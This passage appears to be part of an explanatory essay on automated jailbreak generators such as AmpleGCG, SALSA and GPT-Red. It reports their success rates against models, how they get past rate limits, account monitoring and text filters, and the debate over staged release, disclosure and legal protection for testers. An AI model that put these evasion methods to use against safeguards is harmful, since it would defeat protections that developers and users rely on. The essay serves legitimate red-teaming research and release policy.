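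An attacker can weaken rate limits and account monitoring by spreading attempts across many accounts, and a classifier may miss a whole style of attack. In a 2024 test, Liao and Sun got AmpleGCG past a filter for improbable text and succeeded on 80% of requests, using 100 suffixes per request. None of these controls affects someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

The attacker also has to find the useful answer among many failures. A judge model can sort the replies, but it can often mislabel a confused answer as harmful, as the errors in AmpleGCG's training data show. A novice may not be able to tell whether dangerous-sounding instructions would work.

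GPT-Red reduces the number of failed final attacks by testing drafts first. If the target were another company's model, the company could detect those drafts as well as the final attack. An attacker can avoid this by practising on a close copy of the target, as GPT-Red did before attacking the vending machine agent.

### How long a released attacker stays useful

A released generator doesn't improve unless someone retrains it, while developers keep updating the models it attacks. Rajput and Subramanyam expect SALSA to need new suffixes and retraining as safety training changes. If they are right, a trained attacker will go out of date sooner than its training code, which others can use to train attackers against newer models.

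The early evidence doesn't show a steady decline in attack success against newer models. With 200 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG succeeded on 74% of requests against the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 92% against the January 2024 version. It also did better against GPT-4o than against the older GPT-4, although the difference was only five requests out of 50.

A new defence can reduce an attacker's success more than a newer target model does. Circuit breakers, for example, stopped nearly all of AmpleGCG-Plus's attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. However, GPT-Red's stored prompt injections were less effective on later GPT-5 models.

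The newest closed models in the published tests of AmpleGCG, AmpleGCG-Plus and SALSA are from the GPT-4o series. GCG's low success on newer closed models suggests that generators trained on its suffixes would also do badly on them, but these tests can't confirm it. Developers can't update every copy of an open model, though, so an old copy of Llama-2 remains as vulnerable as it was in 2023.

Benchmark results also can't show whether anyone has used a released generator to cause harm. Liao and Sun promised to monitor how people apply their findings, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without its makers' knowledge. If the makers offered it as a hosted service instead, they could keep records of its use and withdraw access.

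### Research norms and staged access

Many machine-learning papers include a checklist with a question about how the authors have protected releases with a high risk of misuse. Suggested measures include usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters. According to the checklist, effective safeguards are difficult to provide, and authors need only make a good-faith effort.

Teams interpret this question differently. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), which covers attacks on AI agents, reports that the affected operators were informed and that sensitive attack text was removed from the public version. The rest is shared under terms that forbid redistribution and commercial reuse. The checklist for *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing AI systems that act in the physical world, answers the same question with "N/A" because the platform combines attack methods that are already public.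 By the MLCommons test, that answer is incomplete, because putting public methods into one working tool can still reduce the time and skill an attacker needs.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends against complete openness by default. Teams can publish overall results, broad attack types, scoring methods and sanitized examples. Before releasing more, they should consider how severe the weakness is, how well the attacks transfer, how easily someone could use them at scale, and whether developers can fix the problem. A trained generator is designed to be easy to use at scale, so the decision depends largely on which models it can attack and how well those models' developers can respond.

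Similar caution applies to attackers that store their knowledge as text. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes a system that keeps a written memory of successful strategies. The paper treats these records as sensitive because others could reuse them, and recommends sharing them only in sanitized form, with access controls and for a clear defensive purpose.

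Security researchers often report a software flaw privately and publish the details after the maker has had time to fix it. This works well for a specific flaw in one product. For example, OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities that GPT-Red found in the vending machine agent, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published the results.

Private reporting fits jailbreaks less well, because many models share the weakness and no single patch removes it. *AMT-X* (2026), which presents a system for testing models over several messages, therefore treats its findings as a known risk rather than a zero-day, a flaw the maker has had no time to fix. It withholds full conversations and attack texts but offers affected companies details of its tests on request.

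A team could still release a trained attacker in stages. Developers of the affected models could use it first, then approved researchers, and the public only after newer models had become resistant. *CyberDualEval* similarly recommends testing frontier models for dual-use cyber risk before public release. It also points out that the same request can serve defence or attack, which is one reason for access rules to consider who is asking as well as what they ask for. Delaying public release helps only if developers use the time to improve their models, and it can't protect old copies of open models.

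### Laws and protection for testers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act gives these companies a reason to build or obtain strong attackers but doesn't require them to publish the attackers. In the United States, voluntary draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers to assess how people could misuse a model before deploying it.

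Outside researchers who test a closed model with AmpleGCG send it hundreds of harmful requests, which are hard for the company's monitoring system to distinguish from a real attack. The company may suspend their accounts, and its terms of use may forbid the test. Under "safe harbour" proposals, companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and report what they find. Companies would still need a way to recognize those researchers, such as registration before testing, because a criminal who gets caught could claim to be one.
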